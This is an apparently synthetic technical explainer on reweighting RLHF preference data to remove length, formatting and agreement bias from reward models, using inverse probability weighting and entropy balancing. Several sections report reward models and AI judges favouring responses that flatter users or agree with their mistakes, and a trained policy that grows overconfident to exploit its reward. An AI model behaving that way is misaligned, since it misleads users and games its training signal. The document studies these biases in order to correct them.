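# Reweighting preference data to remove length and style bias from reward models

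## How reward models come to prefer long, formatted and agreeable responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Companies that build language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers. People first compare pairs of responses. The reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that earn high scores. Because human comparisons are slow and costly, the reward model scores a vast number of responses that nobody reads, and its mistakes carry over into the assistant's responses.

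Some of those mistakes are systematic. Many reward models score responses higher for being long, using bold text and bulleted lists, or agreeing with the user. Each of these is a cue, meaning a surface property that can predict which response people chose but is not itself quality. The cues are in the comparisons before training starts, so researchers have asked whether they can correct for them there by giving some comparisons more weight than others. The methods for choosing these weights come largely from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to estimate causal effects from non-experimental data.

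### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x, two responses, and a label saying which one the labeller preferred. The preferred response is the chosen one (y⁺) and the other is the rejected one (y⁻). The labeller may be a person or another language model. To get from labels to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

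P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average log loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

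A single preference pair can show how a reward model learns to favor length. Suppose the prompt asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. The chosen response correctly names quantum superposition in 200 words, and the rejected one wrongly names entanglement in 100. A toy reward model gives a response a points for being correct plus b points for every hundred words. The chosen response leads by one unit on both counts, so the loss is −log σ(a + b). This is 0.69 when a and b are both zero, and raising either one to 1 lowers it to 0.31. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, therefore raises both by equal steps, and the model learns to reward length as well as correctness. Pairs in which a short correct response beats a long wrong one are needed to push b back down, because their loss is −log σ(a − b).

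Training the language model against the reward model makes a small bonus matter more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the standard objective, in which the language model maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales. If a bulleted list earns one extra point, the probability of the version with the list, relative to the same response without it, rises by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 150 at β = 5.

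Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the preference pairs, using the same log loss but no separate reward model. Its implicit score for a response is the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, up to a scaling factor and a term that depends only on the prompt.

### What current reward models score highly

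Length is the oldest known cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies, from the first use of RLHF on language models to 2026, in which scores rise with length regardless of content. It also lists other cues, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace. The imbalance in the data is often mild, and across open datasets the longer response is the chosen one 56–63% of the time. Any account of length bias has to explain how such a mild imbalance produces a strong preference in the reward model.

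A correlation between score and length doesn't show whether a reward model responds to length itself or to something that comes with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of responses that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. The five features were length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 queries and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite a response to each query to amplify the feature. To add jargon, for instance, it changed a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Because a model tends to make other improvements when it rewrites, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to reverse the amplification,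 then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured two rates in four reward models, all trained on the open Skywork preference collection, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the amplified version, and miscalibration is the share in which its preference goes against the human majority. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases over all five features, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

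The reward models' preference was most skewed for structure, but people liked lists too, so structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, around 15%. The reward models favored sycophantic responses about as much as people did, while the language-model judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The samples are small, with 100 pairs per feature, all single-turn and in English, so the ordering of the features is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

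The same team looked for the origin of these biases in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two responses was structured, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Part of that amplification comes from how reward models score responses. A Bradley-Terry model that could use only structure would fit a 65.5% rate by giving structured responses a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. But a fixed bonus of any size makes the structured response score higher every time the two are otherwise equal, so a tendency in the labels becomes a consistent preference in the model.

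A small amount of biased preference data can teach a reward model to favour formatted responses. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of at most 71,600 training pairs, then trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs per format, in which the two responses differed only in whether they had the format. The model favoured lists in 51% of the list pairs and bold in 57.5% of the bold pairs. They then added training pairs that also differed only in format, with the formatted response marked as the chosen one. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, about 500 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold to 88%. With list pairs at only 0.14% of the data, the model favoured lists in 71.5% of the test pairs.

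Format is the only feature of these added pairs that a reward model can use to lower its loss, so 500 ordinary pairs would presumably have less effect. But preferred responses in ordinary data also tend to have more formatting. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the others. In data judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. When they used the reward model trained on the added pairs to train language models, bold text and lists became more common in the output, especially with methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training.

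Reward models come to prefer agreement with the user in a similar way, with worse consequences. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to questions, sampled 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a language model write many candidates per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on that 30–40% of prompts and reduced it on the rest.

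Some newer reward models penalize length instead of rewarding it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of a major benchmark, on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer of about 170 words, then with a padded correct answer of about 480. An older model chose the concise answers no more often than chance but chose the padded ones at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, did the reverse and gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Agreement with the user also still swayed the models. On questions they judged correctly when the user offered no opinion, they scored a user's wrong suggestion above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

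### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

Researchers usually compare remedies for length and formatting bias on *RM-Bench*, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built from chat, code, mathematics and safety prompts. Each prompt has a correct response and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote both in most of the benchmark, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the style of a stronger system. Each response comes in three styles: the detailed original, formatted in Markdown (headings, bold, lists); the same text without the Markdown; and a concise summary. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairings, which fall into three splits.

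| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct response in Easy pairs, is matched in Normal pairs, and favours the wrong response in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best performer of 2024, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where random guessing would score 50%. It scored 28.4% on the Hard pairs in mathematics.

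In the benchmark's example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about superposition and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect version's score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer, incorrect version then has a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct sentence.

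Scores have since risen. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reached an average of 82.6% over the splits with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.1% for the 2024 leader. They kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data, using human annotators and language models together to select 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. Without that selection, the gap between Easy and Hard returns. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the earlier Skywork data and measured 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

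### Length as a treatment

Removing length bias assumes that we can separate the effect of length from the effects of features that accompany it. In causal inference, the *treatment* is the supposed cause, here whether a response is long or short. The *outcome* is what the treatment may affect, here whether the labeller chooses the response. Every response has two *potential outcomes*, the labeller's verdict if it were long and the verdict if it were short with the same content. The causal effect of length is the difference between the two. We can't observe this effect directly for a single response because the labeller saw only one version. A *covariate* is any other measured feature, such as the topic. A *confounder* is a variable that influences both treatment and outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other.

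Labellers can choose long responses more often without preferring length if a confounder, such as which model wrote the response, affects both length and their choices. In a hypothetical dataset, every pair compares a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model. Labellers ignore length and choose the strong model's response 80% of the time. The strong model writes long responses 80% of the time and the weak model 20% of the time, so 80% of the long responses come from the strong model. Labellers therefore choose 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the long responses and 32% of the short ones, although padding a response would not change their choices. The 36-point gap disappears among the strong model's responses alone, where labellers choose 80% of both the long and the short ones.

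The labeller can also be a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and both responses together as the treatment and the label as the outcome. They point out that labellers have often written the prompts too. A medical expert asks niche questions, which draw dense, technical responses, and also likes such responses more than a lay user would. Pooling data from the two groups therefore makes jargon seem to improve responses for everyone, when the effect comes from the experts' preferences. Recovering causal effects from such data requires measuring the confounders and adjusting for them. It also requires positivity, meaning that every relevant combination of cue and content has a non-zero chance of appearing in the data.

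The same vocabulary applies to a finished reward model, with its score as the outcome instead of the label. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, and tested it on a case with a known answer. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A simple comparison of average scores then suggested that an opening vowel lowered the score, while the double rewrite correctly put the effect near zero. On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did, so raw correlations between length and score overstate length bias. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons, but that seems too strong given later results. Bharadwaj and colleagues still found a preference for verbose versions with the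 double rewrite, and Fein and colleagues found an effect of length in all five of their models, though not always in the same direction.

Length can also affect the label directly, without a confounder. If labellers choose a response because it is long, adjusting for the strength of the writer or the expertise of the user will not remove that effect. It is disputed whether this effect is a bias or a preference. To deal with biased pairs, one can weight them, replace them with better ones, or train on them as they are and correct the model afterwards.

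## The case for inverse probability weighting

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 preference pairs and the longer response won in 600 of them. Even if every label is fair, a reward model trained on this data learns to favour length, because at the start of training 600 pairs increase the reward it gives for length and only 400 decrease it. Weighting each of the 600 pairs by 0.83 and each of the 400 by 1.25 would give both groups a total weight of about 500, so these effects would cancel.

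If the bias lies in the joint distribution of length or style cues and preference labels, a remedy should change only that distribution. Inverse probability weighting does this without discarding pairs, relabeling them, or using a language model to write new responses. The loss and the network keep their form. A script can compute the weights once, before training, and anyone can inspect them. The same weights can also be used in DPO.

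The mathematics fits on one line. Let P be the distribution that produced the data, Q the distribution we would rather have had, and ℓ the loss on a pair. Then

E_P[w · ℓ] = E_Q[ℓ], where w = Q / P

as long as P gives some probability to every kind of pair that occurs under Q. The equation holds for any loss and any network. The open choices are which Q to aim for and how to estimate the ratio.

### The propensity score

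Survey statisticians faced the problem first. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) presents an estimator for samples in which some members of the population were more likely to be selected than others. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains that a unit with probability π of entering the sample gets a weight of 1/π, so a household with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten households.

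Causal inference carries this over from selection to treatment. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving the treatment given the measured covariates:

e(c) = P(t = 1 | c)

t is 1 for treated units and 0 for the others, and c is the list of covariates. They proved that treated and untreated units with the same score have the same distribution of covariates, so the score can replace the full list of covariates when comparing the two groups. The comparison can be read as a causal effect only if every confounder is measured and positivity holds, meaning that every unit's score is strictly between 0 and 1. A randomised trial fixes the score by design, but in other studies the analyst has to estimate it, often with logistic regression.

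Rosenbaum and Rubin used the propensity score to match units, sort them into groups and adjust regressions. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) uses weighting instead, with the effect of the drug AZT on patients with HIV as its running example. It weights each patient by one over the probability, given the covariates, of the treatment the patient actually received. This creates a "pseudopopulation" in which a patient with a weight of 4 appears as four copies. In that population, the measured covariates no longer predict who gets the drug, but the drug's effect is unchanged.

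Consider the hypothetical dataset where a strong model writes long responses 80% of the time, a weak model does so 20% of the time, and labellers ignore length. Out of 100 responses from the strong model, the 80 long ones each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the 20 short ones a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so each group has a total weight of 100. For the weak model, the 20 long responses get a weight of 5 and the 80 short ones a weight of 1.25. Both models now contribute equally to the long responses and to the short ones. Labellers chose 80% of the strong model's responses and 20% of the weak model's, so in the weighted data they choose half of the long responses and half of the short ones. In the raw data, the rate for long responses was 36 percentage points higher, and weighting removes this gap without changing any labels.

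### Label-balancing weights

In that example the weights made length independent of who wrote the response. Much of the machine-learning literature uses weights with a different aim, which is to make the cue independent of the label. The formula is

w = P(label) / P(label | cue)

and the label, not the cue, stands where the treatment stood in the propensity score. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, derive it for image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass behind them. One can write the distribution of the data as a product of three factors: how often each cue value occurs, how often each label occurs given the cue, and which inputs occur given both. Multiplying by w replaces the middle factor, P(label | cue), with plain P(label) and leaves the other two alone. Cows and penguins then appear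 equally often on grass and on snow, and the pictures within each combination are the same as before.

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) derive the same weights, P(label) P(cue) / P(label, cue). They prove that if the label affects the input only through certain relevant features, and those features can be recovered from the input, the best possible predictor under the balanced distribution uses only those features. Its error also stays the same however the association between cue and label later changes. This matters for a reward model because the language model trained against it will soon produce responses unlike those in the data.

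Makar and colleagues ran their most realistic test on chest X-rays. They under-sampled women without pneumonia, so that most women in the training data had the disease and most men did not, and a network could lower its loss by recognising sex. They then tested on data where sex did not predict pneumonia, and scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An ordinary network scored 0.62, and the same network with weights scored 0.69. A network with both weights and a penalty on internal features that differ between the sexes scored 0.75. The ordinary network's score had a standard error of 0.066 over five runs, so the gain from weights alone is uncertain. A network with the penalty but no weights scored 0.70. On data like the training set, it scored 0.75, while the network with both scored 0.85.

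Puli and colleagues report larger gains, again using a penalty as well as the weights. In one experiment, the colour of handwritten digits predicted the label in training and the opposite label in the test. Accuracy rose from 10% to 75%, the highest any model could reach without using colour. It also rose from 66% to 83% on birds whose usual backgrounds were swapped in the test, and from 37% to 61% on X-rays pooled from two hospital collections, where guessing would give 50%.

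Puli and colleagues add a penalty because weighting stops a cue from predicting the label by itself, but not in combination with other information. For example, the number of correct statements per hundred words rises with quality and falls with length. In label-balanced pairs, length alone no longer predicts the winner, but this ratio does, and a reward model that relies on it will lower a response's score for every added word. The penalty pushes the network towards internal features that, together with the label, are independent of the cue.

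Preference data also differ from these images in their causal order. The theory assumes that the label comes first and shapes the input. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption for biographies, in which a person's occupation (the label) determines the duties described, and gender (the cue) determines the names and pronouns. In preference data, the text comes first and the labeller then judges it. Makar and colleagues note that their results extend to other causal orders if the association between cue and label is purely spurious. That condition holds unless length itself influences the labellers' choices.

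### Content-balancing weights

The other scheme is IPW in the sense of Robins and colleagues, with the cue as the treatment:

w = 1 / P(cue | prompt, content)

Content here means whatever has been measured about the two responses apart from the cue, such as correctness, topic and a quality rating. These weights make the cue independent of that content. If better responses tend to be longer, pairs in which the better response is shorter get more weight, so that length no longer predicts quality.

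Choosing the cue as the treatment makes the propensity practical to estimate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define a propensity for the whole treatment, the probability that a particular prompt appears with two particular responses. Nobody can estimate that from the data, because usually at most one person judges any given pair of texts. Estimating the probability that the longer response comes first, given a few measured features, is an ordinary classification problem. Those features should include the prompt because the right length depends on the task. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, readers want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

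The two schemes give different results when labellers have some preference for longer responses. Suppose the better response is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and labellers pick it 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. The longer response then wins 630 + 90 = 720 times. Content-balancing weights, scaled to average 1, are 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for pairs in which the better response is longer and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for the others. Label-balancing weights are 0.5/0.72 = 0.69 for pairs that the longer response won and 0.5/0.28 = 1.79 for pairs that it lost.

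| Weights | Share of weighted pairs won by the longer response | Length bonus learned by a model that sees only length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.94 points |
| Content-balancing | 60% | 0.41 points |
| Label-balancing | 50% | 0 |

Labellers chose the longer response 72% of the time, partly because better responses were longer. Content balancing removes that part. If length and quality were unrelated, labellers would still choose the longer response 60% of the time, which reflects their own reaction to length. Label balancing removes this preference too, and can make a reward model that also recognises quality penalise length.

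Content-balancing weights also have a limit. They depend only on the prompt and the responses, so they don't change how likely labellers are to prefer one given response to another. A reward model that could measure quality perfectly would learn the same scores with or without them. The weights help because real networks measure quality imperfectly and use length as a proxy for it. In the weighted pairs, length no longer predicts quality, so using it as a proxy for quality no longer helps the model predict preferences.

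### Computing the weights for preference pairs

Both schemes follow the same steps.

1. Randomise the order of the responses. Many datasets list the chosen response first, so "the first response won" is true of every pair and there is nothing to predict. Swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs and set the label to 1 if the first one won. P(label) is now one half.
2. Measure the cues in both responses and take the differences, first minus second. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts the breaks between paragraphs. A short script can also count bold phrases and list items, while agreement with the user takes a classifier or a language model to detect.
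3. Fit a model of the probability that goes in the denominator. For label balancing it predicts the label from the cue differences. For content balancing it predicts the cue, for instance whether the first response is longer, from the prompt and the measured content.
4. Compute the weights by dividing by the probability the model gave to what actually happened.
5. Stabilise the weights, so that they average about 1, and clip the extreme ones.
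6. Check the balance. After label balancing, the weighted average of each cue should be the same in chosen and rejected responses, and a fresh classifier should do no better than chance at predicting the label from the cues. After content balancing, the weighted quality ratings and topics should look the same whichever response is longer.
7. Train the reward model on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, −Σ wᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) / Σ wᵢ.

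The last step takes one extra multiplication per pair, and developers already weight losses this way for other reasons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss that multiplies each pair's term by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much better the chosen response is.

The third step needs the most care. For label balancing, the simplest choice is a logistic regression on the cue differences with no constant term, which is a Bradley-Terry model that scores responses only by length and formatting. Each pair's weight is 0.5 divided by the probability that this model gave to the labeller's choice. The weight is close to 0.5 when the cues predict the choice with near certainty, and rises above 1, with no upper limit, when the choice goes against the cues. A more flexible model can capture, say, a preference for length that levels off after 300 words, but it can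 also memorise the data. It would then give every observed label a probability near 1, so every weight would be near 0.5 and the reweighting would have no effect. Puli and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting, in which they split the data into parts and compute the weights for each part with a model trained on the others.

In content balancing, a model given the full text of both responses can use word counts to predict which is longer with near certainty, so the measured content has to exclude the length cue.

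Length differences are continuous, and reducing them to "longer" or "shorter" loses information. Label balancing is easy to adapt to continuous differences because it still predicts a yes-or-no label. Content balancing needs a ratio of densities, how common a length difference is overall divided by how common it is given the content. Robins and colleagues estimate both densities with normal distributions. Suppose length differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 words, and that for one pair, given its content, the expected difference is +60 words with a standard deviation of 80. If the actual difference is +60, the weight is 0.67. If it is −60, the weight is 2.06.

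Stabilising means replacing the 1 in the weight's numerator with the overall probability of the observed treatment. For a yes-or-no cue in randomly ordered pairs, that probability is one half, so stabilising only halves every weight. Robins and colleagues call stabilising essential for continuous treatments, because the unstabilised weights have infinite variance.

Clipping raises any estimated probability below a small number ε to ε and lowers any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* calls this truncation. With ε = 0.05, no label-balancing weight can exceed 10. The review describes a trade-off between bias and variance, since clipped weights no longer balance the data exactly but prevent a few unusual observations from dominating. Trimming, according to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, instead drops the observations in the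 tails. In preference data, this would remove the pairs that most sharply contradict the cue.

### How much data the weights use up

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The average of n independent measurements with variance s² has variance s²/n. With weights, the variance of the average becomes s² Σw² / (Σw)². Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would carry the same information:

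n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The longer response won 600 of the 1,000 pairs, so the label-balancing weights are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for those pairs and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for the other 400. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 600 × 0.694 + 400 × 1.563 = 1,042, which gives an effective sample size of 1,000² / 1,042 = 960. Removing the association between length and label is therefore equivalent to losing 40 pairs.

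If the longer response won 950 of 1,000 comparisons, those pairs get a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53, and the 50 pairs in which the shorter response won get 0.5/0.05 = 10. The squared weights now sum to 5,263, with 5,000 coming from those 50 pairs, and the effective sample size falls to 190. The 50 pairs carry half of the total weight, and a labelling error in one of them counts as much as 19 errors among the rest.

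The general formula follows in two lines. When the longer response wins a share p of n pairs, the squared weights sum to

n [p · 1/(4p²) + (1 − p) · 1/(4(1 − p)²)] = n / (4p(1 − p))

and since the weights sum to n, the effective share of the data is n_eff / n = 4p(1 − p). Content-balancing weights for a yes-or-no cue obey the same formula, with p as the share of pairs in which the better response is the longer one. In the example with 700 such pairs out of 1,000, the effective sample size is 840.

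| Longer response wins | Weight if it wins | Weight if it loses | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.89 | 1.14 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96% |
| 63% | 0.79 | 1.35 | 93% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 2.50 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10.00 | 19% |

The best argument for trying inverse probability weighting is that it should lose little information, because the imbalance that leads reward models to favour length is mild. In open preference datasets the longer response wins 56–63% of the time, so weighting comparisons to make longer and shorter responses win equally often would lose the equivalent of 1–7% of the data. The formula for this loss was derived for averages, so it gives only a rough estimate for a neural network.

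Clipping the estimated probabilities recovers some of the effective sample size lost to weighting. In the 95% case, keeping them between 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the large weight from 10 to 5 and raises the small one to 0.56, which doubles the effective sample size to 392. But the longer response still wins 68% of the weighted pairs, so a good part of the bias returns.

Discarding pairs can also balance the data. Cutting the 600 pairs down to 400 leaves 800 in total, compared with an effective 960 under weighting, and in the 95% case it leaves 100 compared with 190. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer version. It splits the pairs by whether the chosen response is the longer one, then samples from the two groups, using a temperature setting to make their shares more equal. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split becomes 55/45.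 The paper also adds an explicit length penalty to the loss, so its results do not isolate the effect of the sampling.

### Balancing several cues at once

Correcting for one cue can make a model rely more on others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens of response. Responses became shorter but more confident in tone, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while holding steady on multiple-choice questions. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The penalty was applied to the finished reward rather than the training pairs, but the same problem applies to weights. Because cues are correlated with each other and with quality, training shifts toward another cue when one is no longer rewarded.

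A reward model can also learn a bias towards one feature through other features that correlate with it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a Bradley-Terry model trained on 80,000 Skywork pairs, although it describes the data as having no explicit preference for length. If that description is right, the joint distribution of length and label does not fully explain the bias. Part of the correlation may reflect longer responses being better. Another part may come from formatting, since the Skywork labels also favour structured responses and lists tend to make a response longer. Weights for length alone would not correct for the effect of formatting.

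The remedy is to put all the cues into one model. For label balancing, the logistic regression predicts the label from the differences in length, bold text, list items and agreement together, and the weight is 0.5 divided by the probability of the observed label given all of these differences. This makes the label independent of every combination of cues. Multiplying separate weights for each cue does not achieve this. Suppose the longer response is always the one with the list, and it wins 60% of the time. The product of the two weights is 0.83² = 0.69 for its wins and 1.25² = 1.56 for its losses, so its share of the weighted wins drops to 40%, as far below 50% as it was above 50% before weighting.

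Label balancing has a practical advantage over content balancing because it needs only a model of a yes-or-no label, however many cues there are. Makar and colleagues worked with a single binary cue, but Puli and colleagues used all the pixels around the edge of an image as the cue. Content balancing has to model the joint distribution of all the cues given the content, which gets harder with each added cue.

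Every added cue also splits the data further, and rare combinations of cues cause most of the loss in effective sample size. With several cues, the effective share of the data is the harmonic mean of 4p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is now the probability that a given response wins, as predicted from all the cues. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 pairs the cues predict the winner with 60% probability, and that in the other 100 one response is longer, better formatted and more agreeable, and wins 95% of the time. The effective sample size is then 683, compared with 960 if all the pairs were like the first 900. Clipping the weights would mostly affect the five or so pairs in which the response favoured by every cue lost.

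Someone still has to name the cues, or supply some other knowledge that the inputs and labels don't contain. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this need is unavoidable in general. For any learning algorithm that sees only inputs and labels, there are problems where a predictor with 90% accuracy exists but the algorithm does no better than chance once the association between cue and label changes. One of the paper's methods for text needs no list of cues. It scrambles the word order to remove most of the meaning, trains a model to predict the label from the scrambled text, and uses that model's probabilities to compute the weights. Scrambled responses would keep their length, bold text and flattering phrases, so the method could balance cues that nobody had thought to count. But they would also keep some of their substance. In the question about Schrödinger's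 cat, the word "superposition" identifies the correct response in any order, so the weights would reduce the influence of pairs in which the labeller was right.

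## The case for entropy balancing and other weights that target balance directly

Inverse probability weighting balances the cues only as well as the model estimates the probabilities. Suppose that in each of two preference pairs, the observed label had a 5% chance given the cues, so both pairs should get a weight of 20. If the model estimates 1% for one and 9% for the other, the weights become 100 and 11. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) uses the same probabilities to show how dividing by a small number magnifies a small error. It also warns that weights from a misspecified model may fail to balance the data at all.

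Analysts usually check the balance, change the propensity model and check again. Imai and Ratkovic (2014), in *Covariate balancing propensity score*, note that this has been called the "propensity score tautology", because the estimated score counts as right when it balances the covariates. A more complex model may still fail to balance them, as a numerical example in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (2016) indicates. Kallus (2018), in *DeepMatch*, points out that neural networks tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they classify well, which makes the weights volatile. The alternative is to solve directly for weights that pass the balance check.

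### Entropy balancing

*Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (Hainmueller, 2012) proposed the method for studies that compare a treated group with an untreated one. The analyst lists the moments that should match, such as the averages and variances of the covariates. The method finds weights for the untreated group that make those moments exactly equal to the treated group's. Many sets of weights can do this, so it picks the set closest to uniform, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Survey statisticians had long used similar methods to make samples match census totals.

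Hainmueller tested entropy balancing on a job-training programme that a randomised trial had found to raise earnings by $1,794. He kept the 185 participants but replaced the trial's control group with 15,992 people from a general survey. A raw comparison suggested that training lowered earnings by $8,506. Entropy balancing on 52 covariate terms gave an estimated gain of $1,571, with a 95% confidence interval from $97 to $3,044. Propensity weights from a logistic regression on the same 52 terms left several of them unbalanced and made the imbalance worse in a few.

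In Hainmueller's hardest simulation, with 300 units, propensity weighting had a mean squared error 4.6 times that of entropy balancing. With larger samples and a correctly specified propensity model, the two methods had similar bias, and entropy balancing's remaining advantage was lower variance.

### Entropy balancing for preference pairs

No published work appears to have applied entropy balancing to reward-model training, so the version for preference pairs is a derivation, not a tested method. The chosen and rejected responses enter the loss together, so each pair needs a single weight. Let dᵢ be the list of cue differences in pair i, chosen minus rejected, for example 80 more words, three more bold phrases and one fewer list item. The weights should solve

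minimise Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) subject to Σ wᵢ dᵢ = 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The first constraint requires the weighted average difference in every cue to be zero. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier to each constraint and add them to the objective:

L = Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) + λ · Σ wᵢ dᵢ + μ (Σ wᵢ − 1)

Here λ holds one number per cue. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives log(n wᵢ) + 1 + λ·dᵢ + μ = 0. The weight is therefore proportional to e^(−λ·dᵢ), and since the weights sum to 1,

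wᵢ = e^(−λ·dᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−λ·dⱼ)

Substituting this back into L leaves the dual problem of choosing the λ that minimises log Σ e^(−λ·dᵢ). With 80,000 pairs and three cues, the computer searches over three numbers instead of 80,000. The function is convex, so any minimum is global. Its slope is minus the weighted average of the cue differences, and the slope is zero at the minimum, so the balance there is exact.

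Entropy balancing still fits a model of the labels, but with a different loss. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, show that the dual of Hainmueller's method fits a logistic propensity model with an unusual loss. In the version for pairs, the dual fits a Bradley-Terry model whose only inputs are the cues, using the loss e^(−λ·d) instead of log(1 + e^(−λ·d)). Zhao and Percival also prove that entropy balancing consistently estimates the average treatment effect on the treated if either the log-odds of treatment or the untreated outcome is linear in the balanced terms.

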